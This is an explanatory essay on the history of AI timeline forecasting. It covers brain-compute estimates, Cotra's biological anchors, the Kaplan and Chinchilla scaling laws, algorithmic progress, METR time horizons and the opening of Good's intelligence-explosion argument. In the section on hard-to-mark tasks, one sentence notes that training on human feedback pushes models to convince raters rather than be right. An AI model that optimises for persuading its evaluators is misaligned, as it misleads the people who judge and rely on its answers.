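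Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, quotes Moravec's view that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances at the time, which leaves open that software could become the limit later. Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether, on this view, AI would advance faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and everyone else lost their jobs.

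Vinge had a broader reason for watching hardware. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network and its users together "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

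He wrote that the computer, network and interface routes all depend on better hardware, which is why he based his forecast on the hardware trend. The biological route depends on hardware less directly. Geneticists need computers to read and compare genomes, for example, but a faster computer won't speed up an experiment that has to wait for an animal to grow.

The comparison with the brain matters mainly for computers that think by themselves. When people and machines work together, the people supply the abilities the machines lack. Vinge considered this approach much easier because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, even though the workstations of 1993 were far below 100 million MIPS.

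### What an error in the estimate costs

Experts disagreed widely about the brain's computing power. At the workshop Vinge described, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Estimates of how far the largest computers of 1992 fell short ranged from a factor of less than a thousand to a factor of ten billion, which a minority suggested.

Kurzweil thought that even errors of several orders of magnitude would "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years". The reason is that exponential growth makes up a fixed factor in a fixed time:

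delay = log₂(error factor) × doubling time

If an estimate of the brain's computing power is 100 times too low, computers will need 6.6 more doublings to match the brain. That would take about 7 years at one doubling a year, or 13 years at one every two years. Kurzweil estimated the delay at about 6 years, and less later in the century, because he projected that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

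The table applies the formula to errors of other sizes. Its last column uses Coyle and Hampton's doubling time for GPUs after 2015.

| The brain needs more computing power by a factor of | Doublings | Delay if one takes 1 year | Delay if one takes 2 years | Delay if one takes 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 7 years | 13 years | 25 years |
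| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 years | 27 years | 49 years |
| 10 billion | 33.2 | 33 years | 66 years | 123 years |

The defence therefore works only while growth stays fast. Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivers about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second per 1,000 dollars, which is about half of Moravec's figure but only 1/400 of Kurzweil's. If performance doubled every year, hardware would close that 400-fold gap in 9 years. At the GPU rate it would take 32 years, and if some physical limit stopped progress before then, the gap would never close. Kurzweil could shorten the wait to about 7 years by counting the cheaper neural-network calculations instead.

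A buyer can also make up a shortfall by spending more. About 400,000 dollars' worth of these cards would in theory reach Kurzweil's figure, which is a lot for a household but not for a company that expects the machine to do skilled work. The assumed price of the machine can shift the date as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power does. Going from a 10-million-dollar supercomputer to a 1,000-dollar machine takes about 13 doublings of computing power per dollar.

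An error in the assumed growth rate of computing power eventually distorts a forecast more than an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power, because it compounds. If the estimate for the brain is wrong by a factor of 100, it stays wrong by that factor. But if computing power doubles every two years and the forecaster assumed it doubles every year, the forecast is too high by a factor of 32 after ten years and about 1,000 after twenty.

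None of this arithmetic helps if hardware isn't what AI lacks.

### The missing software

Kurzweil accepted that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. He called the organisation and content of the computation "the software of intelligence", and thought the most compelling way to get it was to copy the brain. Researchers could start by slicing and scanning a frozen brain. He expected that by 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and record it from inside. He also thought engineers could train large neural networks and let them learn from written documents.

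Vinge was more cautious because he expected false starts with the software. He thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's timetable in their October 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument, human-level AI needs software, and there are three ways to get it: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of them was likely to succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

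Allen and Greaves's main reason for doubting Kurzweil's dates was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so further progress becomes harder. Discoveries such as neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself, had come irregularly and forced researchers to rethink their understanding. They saw no sign in this record of the exponential acceleration that Kurzweil's dates required.

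They argued that a good brain scan would not get around the problem, because engineers would still have to know how the scanned parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared this to simulating a bird in flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy.

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate, says in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* that singularity writers vastly underestimate the brain's complexity, since every brain is unique, changes with experience and never responds to the same input with exactly the same signals. This variation would be a serious difficulty in copying a particular brain. It matters less for a machine that only has to do the same work, because some of the variation may not affect the result.

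Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. His main answer to the complexity brake was that the genome contains the brain's design and is far too small to specify every circuit separately. Much of the brain must therefore consist of repeated patterns. Moravec made the same argument in 1998, noting that humans have 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome.

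The genome limits how much inherited design there is to discover. That design may still be hard to work out, since a short set of instructions can produce behaviour that is very hard to understand. The genome also doesn't limit what a brain learns after birth.

Kurzweil also denied that software had stopped improving. He cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. However, a planning problem has a precise definition and a known test of success, and in 2011 nobody could define the problem of general intelligence as precisely.

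AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had given too little evidence to settle the matter. Judging whether researchers making slow progress towards a distant goal will reach it by 2045 requires measurements of both the distance and the speed, and neither side had them.

Later events count against a central claim by Allen and Greaves, quoted on the website *Existential risk from AI*: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". Without such an understanding, developers have since trained language models that converse, write programs and solve mathematical problems. They took the "from scratch" route, which Allen and Greaves had thought no more promising than the others. Kurzweil had also mentioned this route but had put more faith in copying the brain, which nobody has yet done for a human brain.

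If software is the obstacle, progress may also be less smooth than the growth in hardware. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* raises the possibility of an overhang, in which computers powerful enough to run a human-level program become cheap and plentiful before anyone knows how to write one. Once someone wrote the program, many existing machines could run it. The brain comparison would then give the earliest possible date, and the change would be more abrupt the longer the software took to arrive after that date.

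### Machines within the estimated range

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, produced the most thorough later review of the brain estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, with results in floating-point operations per second:

- **The mechanistic method.** Count the operations needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Kurzweil's multiplication is a simple example.
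- **The functional method.** Find a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scale up, as Moravec did with the retina.
- **The limit method.** Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, a rule known as Landauer's principle. The energy the brain uses therefore limits how much computing it can do.
- **The communication method.** Use the rate at which signals travel within the brain as evidence of its computing capacity.

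Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method and found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, a range that includes both Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at less than 10 per cent. He gave less weight to the functional method, partly because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain, and noted that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggested higher figures.

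He warned that the science was far from settled and that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. He also estimated how much computing power would be enough, and a better program might need much less, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, warns in a general notice on the report that some of the content may be outdated.

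By the time Carlsmith wrote, machines had reached these numbers. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, in the decade when Moravec had expected supercomputers to do so. The American supercomputer Titan exceeded Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ at peak speed in 2012, two years later than he had forecast. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which cost about 1 billion dollars, reached about 4 × 10¹⁷, above the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. A single Nvidia V100 chip, which cost about 10,000 dollars, could perform 10¹⁴ operations per second.

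None of these machines began to think when it passed the estimates of the brain's computing power. This is only weak evidence against Moravec, because he had predicted that the owners of supercomputers would use them for other work. It shows that the hardware could exist for years without the software, as Vinge had expected. The estimates also count only operations, which may be part of the explanation. Carlsmith pointed out that a computer must also store enough information and move it quickly enough, and that these needs are often the bottleneck.

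Moravec also estimated the brain's memory, assuming one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons), or 100 million megabytes in total. The RTX 4090 graphics card roughly matches his estimate of the brain's speed, but it has only 24,000 megabytes of its own memory, about one four-thousandth of what he thought a brain-like program would need.

### From running a brain to training one

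The largest gap in the early forecasts was the computation needed for learning. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the power needed to run a finished program, but developers must first train a machine learning program, which means running it a huge number of times. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

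Moravec partly foresaw this when he suggested that factories would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into every machine. The ratio turned out to be too small. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. A computer 1,000 times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the human brain would need more than six years to perform that many, and an RTX 4090 would need more than 7,000 years.

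In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, added the computing power needed for training to the forecast. Her framework treats computing power as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* divides the framework into two questions: how much computing power it would take to train "transformative AI" with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

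To answer the question of training, Cotra used six "biological anchors", or comparisons with nature:

- **Lifetime:** the computation a brain performs as a child grows up.
- **Evolution:** the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans.
- **Genome:** the training of a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- **Neural network (three versions):** the training of a model that does about as much computation per second as the brain. The versions differ in how long the model must work at a task before it finds out how well it did, from seconds to years.

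She gave the neural-network anchors the most weight and kept back 10 per cent for the possibility that all six were too low.

The anchors differ enormously. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as many, yet GPT-4 could not do everything an adult can. This lifetime total therefore underestimates the computation needed to train a system to match an adult, at least with the methods of 2023. Cotra had set her own lifetime figure much higher.

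The evolution anchor is far larger still, but it may leave out the computing power needed to simulate the environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the environment in which animals evolved is at least as complex as their brains. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution in a computer would have to simulate both.

Cotra combined these requirements with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms. According to her later *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, in 2020 this gave a probability of transformative AI of about 15 per cent by 2036, and a median date of about 2050. Two years later she put the probability at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She revised her estimates because AI had advanced surprisingly fast, she had come to think that training on short tasks might be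 enough, and she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later compared Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with what happened. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, but algorithms improved by about 200 per cent a year, where she had assumed about 30. She had warned in 2020 that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

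Cotra's forecast was too late because, although she had the hardware about right, she underestimated how quickly developers would learn to get more out of each calculation. An error in a growth rate compounds. After ten years, the same hardware achieves about 14 times as much at 30 per cent annual growth, and about 59,000 times as much at 200 per cent. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

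## Turning computing power into ability through statistical learning

Cotra's error was about how calculations become skill, a step that most singularity writers had discussed only briefly. Since about 2012, AI developers have relied on statistical learning for this step, so most of what a finished system can do comes from its training examples.

A language model, the kind of system behind today's leading AI products, predicts text. It takes in a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The model is in effect one very long formula, and its parameters are the numbers in that formula that training can change. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. They start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. Training then repeats the same cycle many times:

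1. The model predicts every token in a batch of text from the tokens before it.
2. The training program measures the prediction error, or loss. For one token this is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 20 per cent gives a loss of 1.61, a probability of 50 per cent gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero.
3. The program works backwards through the formula to find out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the average loss.
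4. It moves every parameter a small step in the better direction and takes the next batch.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, typically ran 250,000 of these cycles with about half a million tokens in each. They also worked out the cost. To predict one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and calculating the corrections takes about twice as much work again. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore needs roughly this many operations:

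C ≈ 6ND

Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations. An RTX 4090 graphics card running at its full rated speed would need 120 years to perform them.

A model that can add will predict the last figure of a sum better than one that can't, so adjustments that lower the loss also tend to build useful skills.

### How learning took the place of the copied brain

Solomonoff had always expected machines to learn, but the best-known singularity forecasts relied mainly on other sources of software. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) devoted a whole chapter to reverse engineering the brain. A later chapter listed neural networks, the family that includes language models, in a toolkit with expert systems, genetic algorithms and several other methods. He wrote that researchers already had impressive models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions,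 and that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. He expected "effective software models of human intelligence" by the mid-2020s. In an interview about the book (*Ray Kurzweil*, Computerworld), he added that scientists could turn the data on a region into a detailed mathematical model rather quickly.

By 2024, Kurzweil's account had changed. *The Singularity is Nearer* attributes recent breakthroughs to better algorithms and "the emergence of big data", with the language models GPT-4 and Gemini as its main examples. According to a Cato Institute review, his history of AI now leads up to connectionism, which uses networks of simple connected nodes. The brain still matters in the book, but much of its role is now in his predictions for the 2030s, when he expects people to connect their brains to computers.

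Capable software arrived by the mid-2020s, but Kurzweil's forecast would be stronger evidence for his theory if researchers had built that software by scanning brains. However, their use of statistical learning instead strengthens the link between computing power and ability. A developer with a learning program can use extra calculations at once, whereas a faster computer is of limited use to someone still waiting for a brain scan. Kurzweil says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his later book as it had in 2005, and language models make direct use of that increase.

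Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, turned this relationship into a general rule in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), writing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He gave the falling cost of computation as the underlying reason. Researchers usually work as if their computers will stay the same, so they try to improve programs by building in what they know about the problem. This helps for a while, but in little more than the length of a typical project, much more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it performs better. In chess, for example, most researchers had tried to exploit a human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search.

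Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover them for itself. This counts against copying the brain's finished knowledge. Kurzweil's argument from the small size of the genome fits this view fairly well, since a compact design that learns most of what it knows is more like a training program than a circuit diagram.

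Sutton's lesson generalises from successes, and the famous ones are in fields such as chess and speech recognition, where anyone can tell whether the machine got it right. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that the pattern had held for 70 years but asked which problems it covers. Sutton gave no figures for how much improvement a given amount of computation produces.

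### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues supplied such figures less than a year later. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that the loss L followed simple power laws. When a developer divides the compute C well between model size and data, the law is

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the data and the way of splitting text into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million times as much. The shape of the network mattered remarkably little, and changing its proportions by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few per cent.

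These returns diminish steeply but in a regular pattern. The trend in compute covered eight orders of magnitude with no sign of bending, so developers could estimate the loss of a model much larger than any they had trained. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must eventually flatten because the loss cannot reach zero. Even a perfect predictor could not know which word a writer will choose next.

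Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into the formula. They trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that no model can remove, the second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

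For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule, which sets how quickly a training run reduces the size of its adjustments to the model. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through overstated the loss a shorter run could reach. Many of their models had also been very small.

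Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a model four times its size. The table shows their formula applied to both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
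| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher had too little training data. Even with infinitely many parameters, its loss would have fallen by only another 0.052. As expected, Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of tests, and it took less computing power to run because it was smaller.

Adding E also changes the predicted gain from the next tenfold increase in compute. With these exponents, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss that can still be removed. For a model like Chinchilla, that part is only 0.25 out of 1.94, so the total loss would fall by less than 4 per cent, compared with Kaplan's 11 per cent.

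Later studies have corrected some details but supported the main rule that parameters and data should grow equally. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found the published margins of error implausibly narrow, but its own fit supported the rule more clearly than the original had. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended balance hardly changes with different ways of counting parameters. The exponent for the removable part of the loss is less settled. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured it at 0.093, compared with the 0.154 implied by Hoffmann's formula, though they used different text and smaller models.

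Developers no longer follow the rule exactly. It minimises the cost of training, but a company that serves millions of users also pays each time the model runs, so it may prefer a small model trained for longer. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes each doubling of model size or data as reducing the loss by only a few per cent.

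### Counting orders of magnitude

Developers can also lower the loss with better methods. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the operations, a run of 10²⁴ operations using it has an effective compute of 10²⁵ operations relative to the old method.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast on this link between computing power and ability in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He measured growth in orders of magnitude because these can be added. He estimated that physical compute was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms were contributing another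 half an order of magnitude a year.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | Forecast for the four years after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

He then compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and suggested that a second jump of the same size might produce something like a PhD graduate or an expert. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it reason step by step, giving it tools, and training it to do what users ask. He couldn't put these gains on the same scale but thought they were of roughly similar size.

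Aschenbrenner's additions are easy to check, but no formula converts effective compute into school years. His argument is best read as an extrapolation from one earlier jump. GPT-4 passed school exams while failing at things young children manage, and the scaling laws don't imply that each order of magnitude brings the same gain in intelligence. Aschenbrenner conceded that the comparison was "highly imperfect" and that his error bars were large.

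### How much of the progress depends on scale

The algorithmic part of the count is harder to measure than the physical part. The usual estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of language models in 2024 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That made methods about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates are suspiciously similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, with halving times between six and eight months, but points out that two concern training and the third concerns running a finished model.

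Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most removals raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together yielded only 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped. Even with estimates for things the team could not test, the total stayed below 100.

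The team found the missing gains when it varied the scale. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process a passage one token after another. The transformer, which replaced them, can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a high loss that small models can achieve, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to typical training budgets of 2023, this gap grows to a factor of 352 against transformers that follow Kaplan's rule. Switching to Hoffmann's rule adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured in logarithms, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains the team could account for.

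Their reconstructed total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than the figure from Ho and colleagues, and it rests on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change the result greatly. But the basic finding, that a better method can help far more on a large computer than on a small one, does not depend on the exact figure.

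This complicates Aschenbrenner's addition in two ways. First, he treated compute and algorithms as separate sources of growth, but if algorithmic gains depend on scale, both will slow when spending on computers does. Second, the growth rate depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, and found that their algorithmic efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Aschenbrenner's historical rate includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, but he applied it to GPT-4, which was already a transformer. That rate may not continue without another change as important.

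Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* objects that the term usually covers any improvement not explained by compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that better data may explain most of algorithmic progress, and warns that changing some assumptions would shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

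In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the effects of model design and training data at small scale. They compared the designs of GPT-2 and the newer OLMo-2, then compared the web text available in 2019 with the much larger and better filtered collections of 2025. The data made more difference, but they call it naive to conclude that work on model design hardly mattered. Their comparison starts after the move to transformers, so it leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. A small experiment would also miss improvements that help only at large scale.

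### From lower loss to useful ability

Chinchilla's loss was only slightly lower than Gopher's, at 1.94 compared with 1.99. This means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 13.6 to 14.4 per cent. Yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether an answer is right, so it can change only slightly even when predictions of the few tokens that matter improve a lot.

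Long tasks magnify small improvements further. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job in 37 per cent of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts. Somebody who needs the whole job done sees this gradual improvement as a change from mostly failing to mostly working.

This makes it hard to predict when a particular ability will appear. In 2021 the best models solved about 5 per cent of MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. Its creators thought that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that new algorithms would probably be needed. Aschenbrenner recounts that models reached 50 per cent within about a year and over 90 per cent by 2024, far ahead of professional forecasts. They improved partly because they were larger and partly because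 they were made to write out their reasoning, a change in method of the kind MATH's creators had expected.

Ability can also rise while the underlying model's loss stays the same. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5 per cent of the time on a set of longer tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Further training raised this to 20 per cent at release, and better training and tools later raised it to nearly 40 per cent. The scaling laws would not have predicted these gains because they cover only the first stage of training, now called pretraining.

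Since late 2024, much of the effort has gone into the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Models trained this way also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each use takes more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to such reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so that all the gains over 18 months came from later training. OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this.

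Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides the recent past in a similar way. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected a new age of research from 2026. If he and SemiAnalysis are right, much of the recent progress has come from the category that Aschenbrenner can measure least well. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's method of counting, but not for his expectation that models would keep improving.

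### Time horizons and capability indices

Because the loss is a poor guide to usefulness, researchers have built measures of ability. One of these, METR's time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR collected tasks, mostly in software, and timed people doing them. For each model, it fits a curve relating success rate to human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

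In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. This changes the trend only slightly, since it amounts to less than a third of one doubling. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time doubled every 4.2 months.

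METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours but warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks can therefore no longer show whether the trend has continued since then.

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models across many benchmarks, or standard tests. A statistical model estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark together, much as chess ratings are possible for players who have never met. Old and new systems can therefore share one scale even if they took different tests. In its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* pages, Epoch AI gives the following scores for leading models:

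| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI found that the best score grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, and it has kept close to that pace since. However, the scale has no natural unit or true zero, so a score of 167 does not mean 11 per cent more ability than 150, and the index does not show how many points a model needs to do a given job.

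Time horizons rise exponentially while the index rises in a straight line, but this difference is mostly a matter of scale, because exponential growth is also a straight line on the logarithmic scale METR uses for task length. Both measures show progress speeding up around 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. As with Kurzweil's hardware paradigms, a smooth curve can continue while the methods that produce it change, and it gives little warning if the next method fails to arrive.

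### Data, reliability and tasks that are hard to mark

Text is the input most likely to run short. Aschenbrenner noted that Common Crawl, a large copy of the web, contains about 30 trillion tokens after simple deduplication, only twice what Llama 3 used. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and developers follow Hoffmann's rule, they need about 2.1 times as much data each year, so doubling the supply covers only about one more year of growth. They can reuse the same text, but the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 passes. Even if all 16 passes were as useful as the first, reuse would postpone the shortage by less than four years.

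He replied that models could learn more from the same text or produce their own training material. A person studying a mathematics textbook stops to think and tries the exercises, whereas a model in pretraining only skims. He also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming has since proved him partly right, because the model's own attempts serve as new data.

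Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data. He thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the data instead. The amount of data is far beyond human experience, since a person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep would need about 95,000 years to read Llama 3's training text. Patel had earlier noted, in *Thoughts on AI Progress (Dec 2025)*, that developers were paying for practice environments that taught models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

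Patel's objection is strong evidence that developers expect the weakness to last for some time, but it doesn't show that the approach will fail. As Solomonoff saw, teaching a skill separately can still be worthwhile when millions of copies of a model can then use it. Jobs that differ from one workplace to the next are a harder case. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that training would require millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow rapid progress but not stop it.

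Reliability is a separate problem, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would correspond to a 99 per cent horizon of only about 10 minutes. Under the same assumption, horizons at every level of reliability would grow at the same rate, so the 99 per cent horizon would reach 12 hours after about six more doublings, or two years at a doubling every four months. Checking the work can make models usable sooner where mistakes are easy to spot, but it helps less where an error stays hidden until it has done damage.

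The last objection concerns work that cannot be marked automatically. A program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid, and Go has a winner, which is why AlphaGo could use self-play to surpass the humans whose games it had learned from. Legal strategy and management have no such test. Developers can instead ask people to rate the answers, which helps. Aschenbrenner cites an early OpenAI experiment in which raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model over 100 times its size without that training. But this method trains models to convince raters, who may not recognise an answer better than their own. METR's tasks and most benchmarks also need clear scoring, so the growth rates above come largely from the kind of work on which models are easiest to train.

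## Feedback: machines that speed up their own improvement

Human researchers developed the training methods behind today's AI systems. According to the third link of the singularity argument, machines will take over more and more of this research, so each improvement will help produce the next. The result could be a short spurt, steady growth or an explosion, depending on how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes.

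### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good opened his 1966 paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. His argument for an intelligence explosion, which Felten quotes in full for Princeton CITP, takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
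2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

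The first three steps are hard to dispute, because the definition already contains most of the conclusion. The fourth requires further assumptions. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good implicitly assumes the process can repeat, with the first machine building a second and the second a third. The gains must also not shrink too quickly. Suppose the second machine is 50 per cent better than the first, the third is 25 per cent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its maker, but none reaches 2.4 times the ability of the first.

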